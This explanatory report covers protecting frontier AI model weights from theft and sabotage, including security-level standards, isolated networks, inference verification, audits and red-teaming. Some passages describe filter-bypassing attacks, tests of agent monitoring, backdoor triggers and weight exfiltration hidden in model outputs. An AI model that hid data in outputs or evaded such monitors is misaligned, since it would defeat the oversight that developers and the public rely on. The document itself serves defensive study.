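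The standard is a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026). Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalog of security controls. An overlay keeps the catalog's wording and adds instructions for a particular use, so a company that already follows the catalog can see what it has to change. The draft covers 43 controls in ten of the catalog's families, including eleven for protecting systems and communications and nine for the supply chain. A company would also need most of the controls in existing high-security government standards, but the draft does not repeat them.

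Under the draft, all work with the protected models takes place on an isolated network. The network can connect several sites through encrypted links, but every machine and access point must be inside a Red Zone, a sealed area that meets the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secrets. Red Zones allow no wireless devices, and an electromagnetic shield keeps stray signals in. The weights are in smaller Weight Enclaves within this network, where only tested and signed code can run. Each enclave must fit in one building, and staff must carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. This could make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centers, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question.

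Three of the controls show how much the standard would change.

SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, requires hardware that caps how much data can leave a Weight Enclave. The cap has to make theft too slow even if nobody notices it. The draft does not set a number. If copying a 2-terabyte model must take two years, the enclave can send out about 32 kilobytes per second, enough for 1.4 million 500-token answers a day. If the thief can compress the copy to 20 gigabytes, the same two years allow only about 14,000 answers a day. That is 14 for each researcher at a company with 1,000 of them, with none left for their AI agents. The draft suggests removing the model's written reasoning from its answers and sending out only results or high-level plans. It also acknowledges that the control fails if the useful output is not much smaller than the model.

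Under PE-2(3), only people with the highest of five private clearance levels can enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Keeping two such people on duty around the clock takes ten, by the same arithmetic as for a SOC, so four sites need 40. Everyone else, including a technician repairing a cooling unit, needs a continuous escort, and what they do must be recorded. The draft also puts every access point to the network inside a Red Zone. Taken literally, this means that each researcher who uses the network needs either an escort or the highest clearance, which is meant for the people in charge of the weights. A later version will probably have to relax this rule or create more kinds of zone.

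SA-4, the control on purchasing, requires contracts for AI chips to include security features such as a built-in identity, tamper protection, encrypted connections between chips, and memory that the host computer can't read. The developer has to agree on these with the chip maker before tapeout, when the chip's design is final and goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues find that existing chips don't fully meet these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on the main processor as well as the AI chip, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. A single developer may have little influence over a chip maker, so this control is easier to meet if several developers ask for the same features.

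The draft has two large gaps. It requires companies to screen outside data for content meant to corrupt a model, but acknowledges that no available method works well enough against a skilled attacker. It also counts misaligned AI models as insider threats but leaves specific measures against them to later versions. The second gap needs attention soon because AI agents broke into real companies in 2026. An isolated network would help contain such agents, but the draft expects AI models to write and run experiments inside it.

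### Anthropic's trial of isolated research

Anthropic has tried some of these ideas on a small scale. *Previous goals*, an archive of Anthropic's safety targets, shows that in February 2026 the company planned to launch research projects on "unprecedented levels of security" by April 1. One of the two projects it chose was a prototype of its main research work under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical protection. The other was a way to verify which weights had produced an answer.

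The first project was due to produce an inventory of components and an early estimate of costs and timelines by May 15. On May 5, Anthropic moved the deadline to September 30 to put the staff and money into general hardening of its systems, which it expected to do more for safety. Early discussions had also made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within the one to two years in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

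The delay was reasonable, because an attacker doesn't need state-level skill if ordinary weaknesses remain unfixed, and Anthropic's general hardening protects against criminals as well as states. But the same choice can come up every few months, because urgent repairs will always seem more valuable than a project that won't improve security for three years. A company can protect long-term projects by giving them their own budget and staff.

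On October 19, Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments and run real types of work in them to measure how much productivity fell. It had examined the systems that would take longest to change and listed the controls it would need. It had begun to put those controls into its live systems and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had not focused on corresponding physical security because it prioritized other work.

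This is fair evidence that some of Anthropic's work can run in isolation, but much weaker evidence that an isolated system would stop a state, which could attack the building instead. The planned deployment covers only inference (running finished models), which is easier to isolate than research because it needs fewer kinds of software and fewer people with direct access. Anthropic's doubts in May were about isolated networks in general, and its October report does not show whether a whole research program could work in isolation.

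### Checking which weights produced an answer

A state with its own strong model may gain little from stealing another, but it could still gain from sabotage. Thiergart (2025) argues in *Security* that the incentive to sabotage grows as AI begins to automate AI research, because a setback of weeks or months might then be impossible to recover from. Sabotage that slightly weakens a model could still waste a lot of computing power before anyone finds it.

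Anthropic's second project, inference verification, is meant to detect when an attacker has broken into the company's systems and changed a model after training.

1. The developer keeps a protected copy of the approved weights.
2. The live service records each request, its answer and the random numbers used to choose the words.
3. A separate, trusted machine repeats a sample of the requests with the approved weights.
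4. If an answer differs by more than normal rounding errors, the system raises an alert.

Suppose an attacker has altered the model so that it misbehaves only when it sees a secret phrase. If the developer repeats a random 1 percent of requests on the approved copy, it has a 95 percent chance of checking at least one of 300 altered answers. An attacker who uses the phrase only a few times would probably escape. The check also can't detect sabotage during training, because the approved copy would contain the same flaw.

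Inference verification can help against weight theft only when the thief hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers. Copying the weights from a storage system doesn't change those answers, so the check wouldn't detect it.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed a related check for this kind of theft that can limit the hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. On a service that sends out 2 terabytes a day, an attacker could still hide up to 10 gigabytes a day. Stealing the full 2-terabyte file would then take at least 200 days, but stealing a 20-gigabyte version could take only two. The check therefore has to be combined with egress limits and monitoring.

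### Whether the loss of productivity is worth it

Anthropic has not published how its prototypes affected productivity, so estimates of the loss rest mostly on expert opinion. Thiergart thinks that the strict compartments of government programs would burden AI companies too much, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to remote data centers. Isolation would also make it harder to use outside software, which researchers use constantly.

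A company can calculate how much isolation would have to reduce the risk of theft to justify slower research. Suppose isolation slows all research by 15 percent, or about 1.8 months of progress a year, and a successful theft would erase a nine-month lead. Isolation then breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by 20 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from one measure. If the company isolates only the fifth of its work that needs direct access to the weights, it loses about 0.36 months a year, and isolation breaks even at 4 percentage points.

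This calculation includes only the company's own losses. Nevo argues that developers bear only a fraction of the harm from a successful attack, and that a company that invests heavily by itself falls behind rivals that don't. If the harm to everyone else were three times the company's own loss, the threshold for isolating all research would be 5 percentage points for society but still 20 for the company. Requiring the same security of every company would reduce the competitive disadvantage, since no company would lose its lead if every rival slowed down by the same amount. It would not help against foreign rivals that ignored the requirement.

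The case for isolation is strongest when it covers only the most capable models and the people who need direct access to them. The rest of the company can work under ordinary network segmentation. The company should have to justify the delay for each experiment it moves inside the isolated network, and show that each experiment it leaves outside can't reveal the weights.

### What governments would have to supply

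*AI Security Priorities* concludes that no company can handle state attacks alone. The experts interviewed for it ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the most important priority, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents. Companies see only attacks on their own systems, while intelligence agencies may know which company a foreign service is targeting and what methods it is using. The agencies can't share much of this unless some of the company's staff have security clearances.

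Vetting is another service that companies can't fully copy. Under the SL5 draft, employees fill in a "Private SF-86", a version of the form that US officials complete for a security clearance. The company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may legally use. Laws in states such as California and Illinois may also limit how it monitors staff. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5.

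Government clearances have drawbacks too. Thiergart considers them too slow for the industry, and many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens. Nevo suggests a separate screening process for AI staff, and cites the rules of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. Any such process would create a dangerous collection of personal secrets. RAND describes how a group based in China used a subcontractor's stolen credentials to break into the US Office of Personnel Management, a breach that affected tens of millions of records from SF-86 forms, which are used in background checks for security clearances. A company that collects similar records on its staff will have to guard them almost as carefully as its weights, because a foreign intelligence service could use them to find people to blackmail.

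Governments also have tools and powers that companies lack. The US government and its contractors can use encryption devices that the National Security Agency has certified to a higher standard than the SL5 draft requires. Nevo wants the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command to attack important AI systems in quarterly exercises, using zero-days and physical break-ins, and then require quick repairs. A private guard force also could not hold off an army. RAND notes that during the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers entered data centers across the country and held at gunpoint employees who resisted.

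The largest proposal is a government-owned data center that meets SL5 and is run with companies, as some US national laboratories are. Nevo estimates that it would cost tens of billions of dollars and recommends starting with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. In an emergency, a pilot site could also house a model found to be dangerous only after training, as OpenAI's Astra was. But this would give the government physical control over the most capable models and give its staff insider access to them. Companies and the public would need to know who could order the use of a model and who could refuse.

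A public promise to punish attacks may deter some of them, but *AI Security Priorities* warns that naming AI systems as strategic assets could advertise their value and weakness. The threat of punishment also works poorly against secret theft, because the victim may never learn that it happened or who did it.

Some of the people who call for government help have an interest in it. *AI Security Priorities* discloses that Irregular, which employs several of its authors, could profit if governments and companies adopt the paper's recommendations, including public-private partnerships. When Anthropic replaced its binding commitments with recommendations for the industry, it argued that one company can't meet the highest security levels alone. That argument is still convincing for classified intelligence, full background investigations and defense against armed attack, which a company can't buy.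 It is much less convincing for secure buildings, isolated networks and chip requirements, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can start on before any government agrees to help.

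## Checking whether the protections hold

A company can build every protection described so far and still be easy to steal from because a setting is wrong or a rule has too many exceptions. Someone has to find these mistakes before a thief does. Checks range from reading the company's own statements to letting outsiders work inside it for months. Stronger checks cost more and reveal more secrets to the people doing them.

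| Method, from weakest to strongest | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The company's statement | What the company intends and which attackers it excludes | Whether the protections exist |
| Document audit | That rules exist and staff recorded following them | Anything that leaves no record |
| Test of one control | That the control works on that day, in that place | Routes around it |
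| Red team with a realistic goal | A complete route to the weights, and whether anyone notices | Routes the team had no time, skill or legal right to try |
| Continuous outside access | Whether protections last as systems change | Whatever the company keeps out of view |

### What statements and records can show

A company's statement is most believable when it admits something embarrassing. In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its own policy in the policy's first year, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. All four concerned tests of its models, which may mean that its security had no lapses or that the company checked security less closely.

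Even a candid company can't report a gap it hasn't noticed. In February 2026 Anthropic gave a rating of "very low" to the risk from models that could help make known biological or chemical weapons. In August it raised the February rating to "low" because the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" (quoted in The Next Web). The safety filters on those platforms had been off for 11 months.

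A document audit goes further by comparing the company's rules with its records. Suppose a company claims that a second person approved all 3,000 requests to open the weights last year, and an auditor checks 60 of them at random. If 5 percent lacked a real approval, the auditor has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only three lacked approval, the chance is about 6 percent, even though one such request is enough for a thief to take the weights. The auditor also can't sample access that went around the approval system and left no record.

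Outsiders who can't see the records sometimes score a company's published safety framework instead, but that score measures only what the company has promised. Suppose a checklist gives ten points for each of ten security measures. One company promises all ten and carries out five, while another promises five and carries out all of them. The first scores 100 and the second 50, although they may be equally well protected. A total can also hide a serious gap, because a company that scores 90 could still have its weights stolen for lack of the tenth measure.

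An internal audit function is a team of employees who test whether the company's security controls work as promised. The team reports to the board, so the executives in charge of security can't quietly drop a bad finding. It can see secrets that the company would never show an outside firm, and it can repeat its tests every month. But its members still depend on the company for their pay, and executives may influence their careers. In its 2024 security plans, Anthropic described an Executive Risk Council that would oversee security and review whether the program met its obligations. The company's leaders would sponsor the council, so it would be part of how they manage security rather than an independent check on them.

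### Testing one control at a time

Testers can check a single control by trying to make it fail, for example by sending a large harmless file to see whether an egress limit stops it. These tests are easy to repeat, and they find faults that nobody would notice by reading the documents.

In February and March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them, according to ai.rud.is. According to thezvi, Anthropic considered all of them less severe than the ones it already knew about. The tester's work was probably useful, but the result is poor evidence that the monitoring is strong, since Anthropic already knew of worse problems.

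AI can make these tests much faster. In October 2026, Anthropic reported on an automated system that looks for ways around the company's biological weapons filters. Anthropic compared the system's attacks with the best ones people had submitted for cash rewards, using eight questions and three generations of filters. The system's attacks did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. The system took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. A company could therefore repeat the test after every change to its filters.

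For its "world-class internal red-teaming" goal, Anthropic tested its defenses against misuse of the product, not against theft, though someone who read only the goal's name and the word "completed" might think otherwise. People competing for rewards may also not be skilled enough to test those defenses well. In thezvi's reading of the August Risk Report, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was much better than Anthropic's other sources at finding new ways past the filters.

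Anthropic's 2024 plans also included fake model weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open them, so opening them should set off an alarm that needs almost no interpretation. A tester can also use them to check the security operations center (SOC) by opening a fake file at 3 a.m. and measuring how long someone takes to respond.

### Attacking with a realistic goal

A red team imitates a real attacker and chooses its own route. To test protection of the weights, the company can place a dummy file of the same size beside the real one and ask the team to get it out of the building or the network. The security operations center (SOC) shouldn't know the date, but a few people elsewhere in the company should, so that they can stop the exercise if it threatens real work.

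The team also needs several starting points. If it has to break in from the internet every time, it may spend its whole budget on the outer defenses and never test the inner ones. So some attempts should begin with control of a researcher's laptop, and others with the full access of an engineer who works on the weights.

A test of a security level has to match the attack that level is meant to stop. SL3 should stop ten professionals working for months, so if two people fail to break in over two weeks, that is weak evidence that SL3 has been met. At SL4 the attacker is a state, and a private red team can't legally threaten an employee's family or tamper with another company's shipment of chips. Unless intelligence agencies carry out the test, as Nevo proposes, a claim to meet SL4 has to rest partly on inference.

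A single failed attack is weak evidence that a system is secure, although a single success proves that a route exists. Suppose a company wants to show that a certain class of attacker has less than a 10 percent chance of success per attempt. A system with exactly a 10 percent chance would survive a single attempt nine times in ten. The company would need 29 independent failed attempts before the chance of such a system surviving them all fell below 5 percent. Few companies can pay for 29 full attacks, so a red team's account of how far it got and what stopped it is more useful than a report that says only that the attack failed.

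Two break-ins in autumn 2026 show how much outsiders can learn. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, had broken into OpenAI using an Anthropic model. The next month, Mowshowitz's *AI #192* (2026) described red teamers who had reached Anthropic's internal chat service, Slack, through flaws in other companies' software. Mowshowitz called the Anthropic break-in the scariest recent hack and noted that both companies do much of their work on Slack.

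Neither break-in was reported to involve the theft of weights, so neither disproves a claim about the innermost defenses. But the OpenAI case is strong evidence that a very small team with a commercially available kind of tool can break into a frontier developer's systems. A thief who can read internal chat could also learn which employees have access to the weights.

### Outsiders who stay

A test result starts going out of date as soon as the developer changes its systems. Anthropic's August Risk Report covered events only up to July 15, a month before publication, and thezvi remarks that a month now seems like a long time. In that time, a developer can add a data center, a supplier and thousands of AI agents. An evaluator with continuous access can check these changes as they happen.

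Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators, who will get deeper access to its models and internal information than outsiders usually have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge in September, according to IBTimes UK's *Altman Matches Anthropic's AI Auditor Pledge While Musk Offers Three-Word Slowdown Backing* (2026). Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support such evaluators, including who pays them, what they can see and how they stay independent.

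How well the pledges work as a check on security will depend on those details. Access to a model helps an evaluator judge what it can do, but to judge whether a thief could steal it, the evaluator also needs permission to attack the network, read the access logs and inspect data centers that belong to other companies. These permissions make the evaluator a new insider whom an attacker could bribe or hack, so the company has to protect the evaluator's account and laptop as carefully as an engineer's.

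Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. This power is of little use until the trust exercises it. thezvi notes that the trust had not requested a review for the August report, and thezvi would have requested one for the next report at the latest.

### The reviews reported in December 2026

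On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. The main finding, as relayed by Faisal, came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, who put both companies at or just below SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) also quotes Brianna Rosen, who once worked at the White House on the National Security Council and has since examined security at the two companies. She said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she called far too low to stop a capable state such as China. According to the article, better protection would require isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and less access for employees. Rosen also wants the government to share classified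 threat assessments and expertise with the companies.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, saw a mismatch between the risks the companies describe and what they spend on security. She said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Anthropic disputed how the article described the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a serious limit, because an outside assessor can't read the company's access logs, measure its egress limits or see whether staff check each other's requests. RAND might have underestimated the protections by missing controls that Anthropic keeps secret, or overestimated them by missing faults that only an insider would see.

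Anthropic has said much the same about states, so that finding doesn't depend on RAND's access. According to both Faisal and ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August Risk Report puts sophisticated insiders (those who can get access to the weights) and states that use new chains of zero-days out of scope. Putting an attacker out of scope means only that the company makes no promise about that attacker, but Anthropic also included itself among the developers that can't yet meet the higher standard.

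The exact level is less certain. "Just below SL3" fits Anthropic's public documents, since Anthropic excludes insiders whom SL3 covers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. But these sources may not be independent, because reviewers without internal access could have relied partly on the same public documents.

The evidence on OpenAI is thinner, because the company hasn't published a comparable list of the attackers it does and doesn't expect to stop. The Hacktron break-in suggests weaknesses, but it doesn't show how well OpenAI protects its model weights. An SL3 rating would also be more useful with a list of the missing measures, because some gaps take much longer to fix than others. A company can add a missing door lock in a week, but stopping attacks by its own engineers may take a year.

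### Whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders

In late 2025, people disputed whether Anthropic was meeting its own ASL-3 standard, under which it had promised to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights, including those by corporate espionage teams. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic probably wasn't meeting the standard, because a model's weights are only as secure as the data centers that hold them.

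Habryka reasoned that a senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose data centers run Claude, could order a team to take the weights. The team could alter access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine of its choice. With unlimited physical access to that machine, the team could then read the weights from memory. Habryka thought it about 50 percent likely that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of this, but only about 6 percent likely that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He objected that Anthropic had promised something it couldn't deliver, though he didn't consider its choice especially reckless.

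Clinton replied on Anthropic's behalf that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, but he couldn't discuss particular partners. He later told Habryka that the policy change of May 14, 2025, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

This answer works only if "insiders" includes people at other companies. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, thought it did, citing a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. He argued that anyone with authorized access poses a similar problem, whoever employs them. Habryka replied that nearly everyone he had asked took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the broader meaning raised the number of excluded people from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights.

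Karnofsky then said he regarded the standard as covering a partner's employees who could physically reach the machines but weren't authorized to access the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, although the judgment wasn't his to make and he didn't know every detail. On this narrower reading, the exclusion doesn't settle the dispute, because a data center technician is an attacker Anthropic promised to stop. The remaining question is whether its controls would stop a technician who had an executive's help.

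Habryka has the better argument about the policy's wording. The policy listed "internal employees" among the attackers it covered and dealt with partners' data centers separately, so few readers would have guessed that an Amazon executive might count as an Anthropic insider. His charge that Anthropic broke its policy remains unproven, because it depends on what someone could extract from the machines in those data centers. Anthropic could answer the charge with attestation records from each provider and tests by a red team that starts with a data center technician's access. An independent assessor could examine the records and the test results in confidence and publish only the conclusion.

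Anthropic called the May 2025 change a minor revision, but made it in the same month that the standard first applied to one of its models. thezvi argues that companies should honor their thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons for an exception. When a company has good reasons to narrow a promise, it should say how many people the change affects. That would have exposed this disagreement at once.

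Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. In its current roadmap, Anthropic promises protections at least as rigorous as today's, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". This commitment is more honest than a promise nobody could verify. It is also much harder to break, because Anthropic could meet it by keeping every existing control, even if attackers became able to defeat them.

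### What an assessor should ask for

A company has good reasons not to publish some of this evidence, including the caveats Anthropic removed from six of the ten controls in its August report. It has much less reason to withhold the evidence from an assessor who has agreed to keep it secret. The assessor can then publish a judgment on how serious the hidden gaps are.

| Evidence to ask for | Signs that the claim is hollow |
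|---|---|
| A list of the attackers the company expects to stop and those it excludes, with contractors and cloud staff named | General phrases such as "industry-leading security", or an important exclusion in a footnote |
| A register of every copy of the weights, which the assessor compares with what is on the machines | A register that covers only the main data centers |
| The full red team report, including the budget, the starting points and every route that worked | A one-line summary, or rules that banned the likeliest routes |
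| The share of staged attacks that the SOC noticed, and how long it took | Only the time from discovery to containment |
| Every current exception to each control, with an owner and an end date | A claim that there are no exceptions |
| Proof that the company repeated failed tests after fixing the problem | A certificate older than the company's newest model |
| A list of incidents that outsiders found first | A record with no incidents at all |
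| Who chose and paid the assessor, and who could edit the findings | Silence about what the assessor was not allowed to see |

An assessor who can get only one of these should ask for the full red team report, because it shows whether the company was willing to look for a route to the weights. A report that describes several successful attacks and how the company fixed the weaknesses they exposed is better evidence of security than one that describes no successful attacks.

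## Fixed standards or changing threat models

An assessor can judge a company against a fixed standard or a set of threats. A fixed standard lists the controls that every covered company must have, such as hardware security keys and a second person's approval before anyone opens the weights. A threat-based approach specifies the attackers a company must stop, such as ten professional criminals with $1 million, and the company chooses how to stop them.

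A company can have every control that a fixed standard lists and still fail a threat-based test because the named attacker could steal from it. It can also fail the fixed standard for lacking a listed control, even if no attacker could use the gap.

RAND's security levels combine the two approaches. Each level has a fixed goal, which is to stop a certain class of attacker, and a benchmark list of controls that can change. For example, better compression has made the SL5 limit on outgoing data too loose, and RAND could tighten the limit without changing that goal.

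What a security level requires also changes a little over time, because RAND defines attackers partly by their budgets. If AI tools let a crime group do for $1 million what used to cost $5 million, SL3 becomes harder to meet even though its definition is the same. A company that reached SL3 in 2024 and has added no protections since may no longer meet it.

### Models from ordinary cybersecurity

Security teams in other industries have long used both fixed standards and changing threat models. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) compares three kinds of framework that AI developers could borrow.

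| Framework | How it organizes the work | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | By type of activity, such as governance or insider security | Gives some protection against threats nobody has foreseen | Makes it hard to tell which activities matter most and which threats they miss |
| Lifecycle | By stage of a model's development and use | Builds security in early | Can omit work that runs through every stage |
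| Threat-based | By the methods attackers use | Prepares defenses for real opponents | Covers only deliberate attacks |

Catalogs of controls fit the functional framework. The best known is NIST SP 800-53, which has about 1,000 controls in 20 families and is the basis for the SL5 draft. The threat-based framework relies on databases of attack methods, such as ATLAS, which the US nonprofit MITRE maintains for attacks on AI systems. In 2023, Ee and colleagues advised developers to start with the functional framework and then add the others, mainly because it had the most detailed guidance at the time. That practical advice is weak evidence about which approach is better in principle.

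Their comparison with nuclear safety is more useful. Most reactors follow a few well-understood designs, accidents tend to unfold in a standard order, and engineers adopt new technology slowly, so a list of required safety layers can stay valid for years. In cybersecurity, systems keep changing, about 20,000 new software flaws are disclosed each year, and attackers look for whatever the defenders missed. An AI developer has both kinds of problem, because its walls, locks and guards change slowly and suit a fixed list of requirements, while its software and AI agents may change every week.

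### The case for naming the attacker

Attackers adapt to the defenses they expect. In the SolarWinds attack, hackers linked to Russia used a software provider's updates to get past standard defenses and infect 18,000 companies. Any list of controls should include installing updates promptly because it stops many attacks, but in this case it helped the malicious code spread.

A standard list of controls works against amateurs and ordinary criminals, who mostly reuse old methods. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on the controls for SL1 and SL2. But a list fails against a state that can study it and spend a year finding a way around it.

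Lists also go out of date. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organization that promotes independent checks on AI companies. In a statement reprinted by Capitol Releases, he argues that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place" won't work. Regulators can update a list, but updates can be slow. If a new attack appears just after a yearly review, the regulator may not consider it for 12 months, and writing a new rule could take another six. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it would grow 27-fold in those 18 months.

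Regular updates are enough for controls that age slowly, such as requiring a second person's approval, but too slow for numbers that depend on the latest attack methods. A rule can avoid this problem by stating the result it requires. For example, a rule that the smallest useful copy of the weights must take at least 30 days to transfer out stays valid when compression improves, while a limit of 50 gigabytes a month becomes outdated.

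Models also differ in how dangerous they are, so a single list of security requirements would waste money on the less dangerous models or leave the more dangerous ones underprotected. A regulator can address this by grouping models into tiers and writing a longer list for each more dangerous tier. METR found tiers of this kind in every company policy it studied for its original 2024 report.

The last argument for naming attackers is that money should go to the weakest defenses. Suppose a thief has four routes to the weights, with yearly chances of success of 12, 3, 1 and 1 percent. Each $1 million spent on a route halves the thief's chance of success there.

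| How the company spends $4 million | Yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|
| It spends nothing | 16% |
| $1 million on each route, as a list might require | 8% |
| $3 million on the worst route and $1 million on the next | 5% |
| The same plan, but the team has confused the worst route with a 1 percent route | 14% |

Focusing on the worst route works better only if the team knows which route that is. With these numbers, the company should follow the list unless it is more than about 64 percent sure which route is worst. An experienced team that tests its defenses often will usually be that sure, but a new company with little security experience may not be and would do better to start with the list.

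### The case for a fixed list

An auditor can check a list of required controls at reasonable cost. For example, the company's logs contain most of the evidence needed to determine whether a second person approved each request to open the weights. A company's claim that it can stop a crime syndicate is much harder to check, since a few failed attacks prove little. To fine a company, a regulator also needs a violation it can prove in court.

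A regulator can enforce a goal too, by staging attacks and fining companies whose defenses fail. This is only a partial answer, because the regulator must be able to afford frequent tests.

The weakest argument for lists of controls is that they make companies easier to compare. Two companies can both have an egress limit while one lets out 100 times as much data as the other. A comparison is useful only if the list specifies how strong each control must be, and those thresholds go out of date faster than the rest of the list.

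Fixed requirements are much better for guiding long-term investments. A chip maker needs exact specifications well before manufacturing begins, and it can't design a chip from a goal like "stop a top-priority state operation". A company that bases its security on a threat model can write its own specifications, but they might change the next year. A shared list of requirements gives suppliers a larger and steadier market.

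The remaining argument is that a company that writes its own threat model can change it under commercial pressure, such as when a product launch is near. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations asked that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They argued that technology companies can't be trusted to write their own rules.

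Companies can also weaken a fixed list of controls by granting themselves exceptions. But each exception to a written control leaves a record, with a name and a date, that an auditor can count, while removing an attacker from a threat model may leave no trace except a changed sentence. A fixed list is therefore harder to relax quietly, provided that the company doesn't control it.

### A developer that passes every control

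A hypothetical developer has all 60 controls on a regulator's list. It encrypts its stored weights, requires two people to open them, and limits how much data can leave. The list exempts approved maintenance traffic from the limit because engineers need that traffic to repair machines.

After the audit, the developer starts using a new support service from its chip supplier. When a chip fails, software automatically sends the supplier a crash report containing everything in the chip's memory. The developer spreads each 2-terabyte copy of its model over 32 chips, so each report contains about 62.5 gigabytes of decrypted weights.

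If 20 chips fail each day and every part of the model is equally likely to be on a failed chip, the supplier will have received all 32 parts after about 130 reports on average, or six and a half days. A criminal who breaks into the supplier's support system can then steal the whole model without accessing the developer's network.

The developer still passes its audit because nobody opened the weight file, the stored copies remain encrypted, and the traffic is going to an approved destination. Something similar happened to the retailer Target in 2013, when thieves used a refrigeration contractor's login to steal about 40 million card numbers. Target had been certified under the payment card industry's security standard that September. The case doesn't prove that the standard was at fault, because a company can let its controls slip after an audit.

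A threat model might have missed the crash reports too, since identifying a crime syndicate as the attacker doesn't lead anyone to check a support service. The two approaches differ once an engineer or a red team notices the route. A developer following the fixed list has broken no rule and can wait for the regulator to add a control, whereas one following the threat-based approach is failing its goal and has to act at once, which it could do by turning off the reports that afternoon.

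### A developer that changes its attackers

Another hypothetical developer has promised to protect its model weights from crime syndicates and its own employees. Three weeks before a release, its security team finds that any one of 60 engineers could copy the weights without help. Fixing this would take eight months and slow down research. Instead, the company changes its threat model to exclude employees with access to the weights, then announces that it meets its goal.

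A company can lower its reported risk by removing insiders from its threat model, without changing any defense. Suppose 60 engineers can access the weights, and each has an independent 0.2 percent chance per year of stealing them or giving in to someone who wants them. If the chance of theft by the remaining attackers is 1 percent a year, the company can report a risk of 1 percent while the real chance of theft is about 12 percent. A fixed standard requiring two people for access to the weights would expose the problem regardless of the threat model.

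The United States has had a similar dispute over nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers that each plant must be able to defend against. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the commission's staff had removed some weapons from a draft after the industry objected. The GAO warned that this made the threat appear to depend on what the industry thought it could defend against. It helps to have a regulator define the threat, but the regulator can also come under pressure.

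It is sometimes reasonable to exclude an attacker from a threat model, and readers can often tell from the reasons given. New evidence about attackers or the harm a theft could do is a good reason to revise a threat model. The cost of a defense is a reason to delay it and disclose the gap, but it doesn't make an attack less likely. Anthropic gave the right kind of reason when it excluded sophisticated insiders in May 2025, because it cited the harms it expected.

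### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's rules come closest to combining a list with named attackers. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for those models and their physical infrastructure. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this requirement in August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply.

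A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter must write a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any others it expects. The code also lists controls for stored weights, interfaces, insiders and testing. The company may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same purpose, and may phase controls in as its models become more capable.

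The code leaves two choices to the company. It has to plan for hackers working for a state only if it expects them, and while it must also plan for insiders, it decides how much access to assume they have. The company must send changes to the Commission's AI Office, but it doesn't need permission to make them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties". According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, written before the bill became law, it "does not prescribe any particular standards". A company could therefore comply by following a framework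 that commits it to little.

SB 53 also has a gap in its reporting rules, because theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. That rule would not require a company to report that a state had stolen a model and used it quietly. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold.

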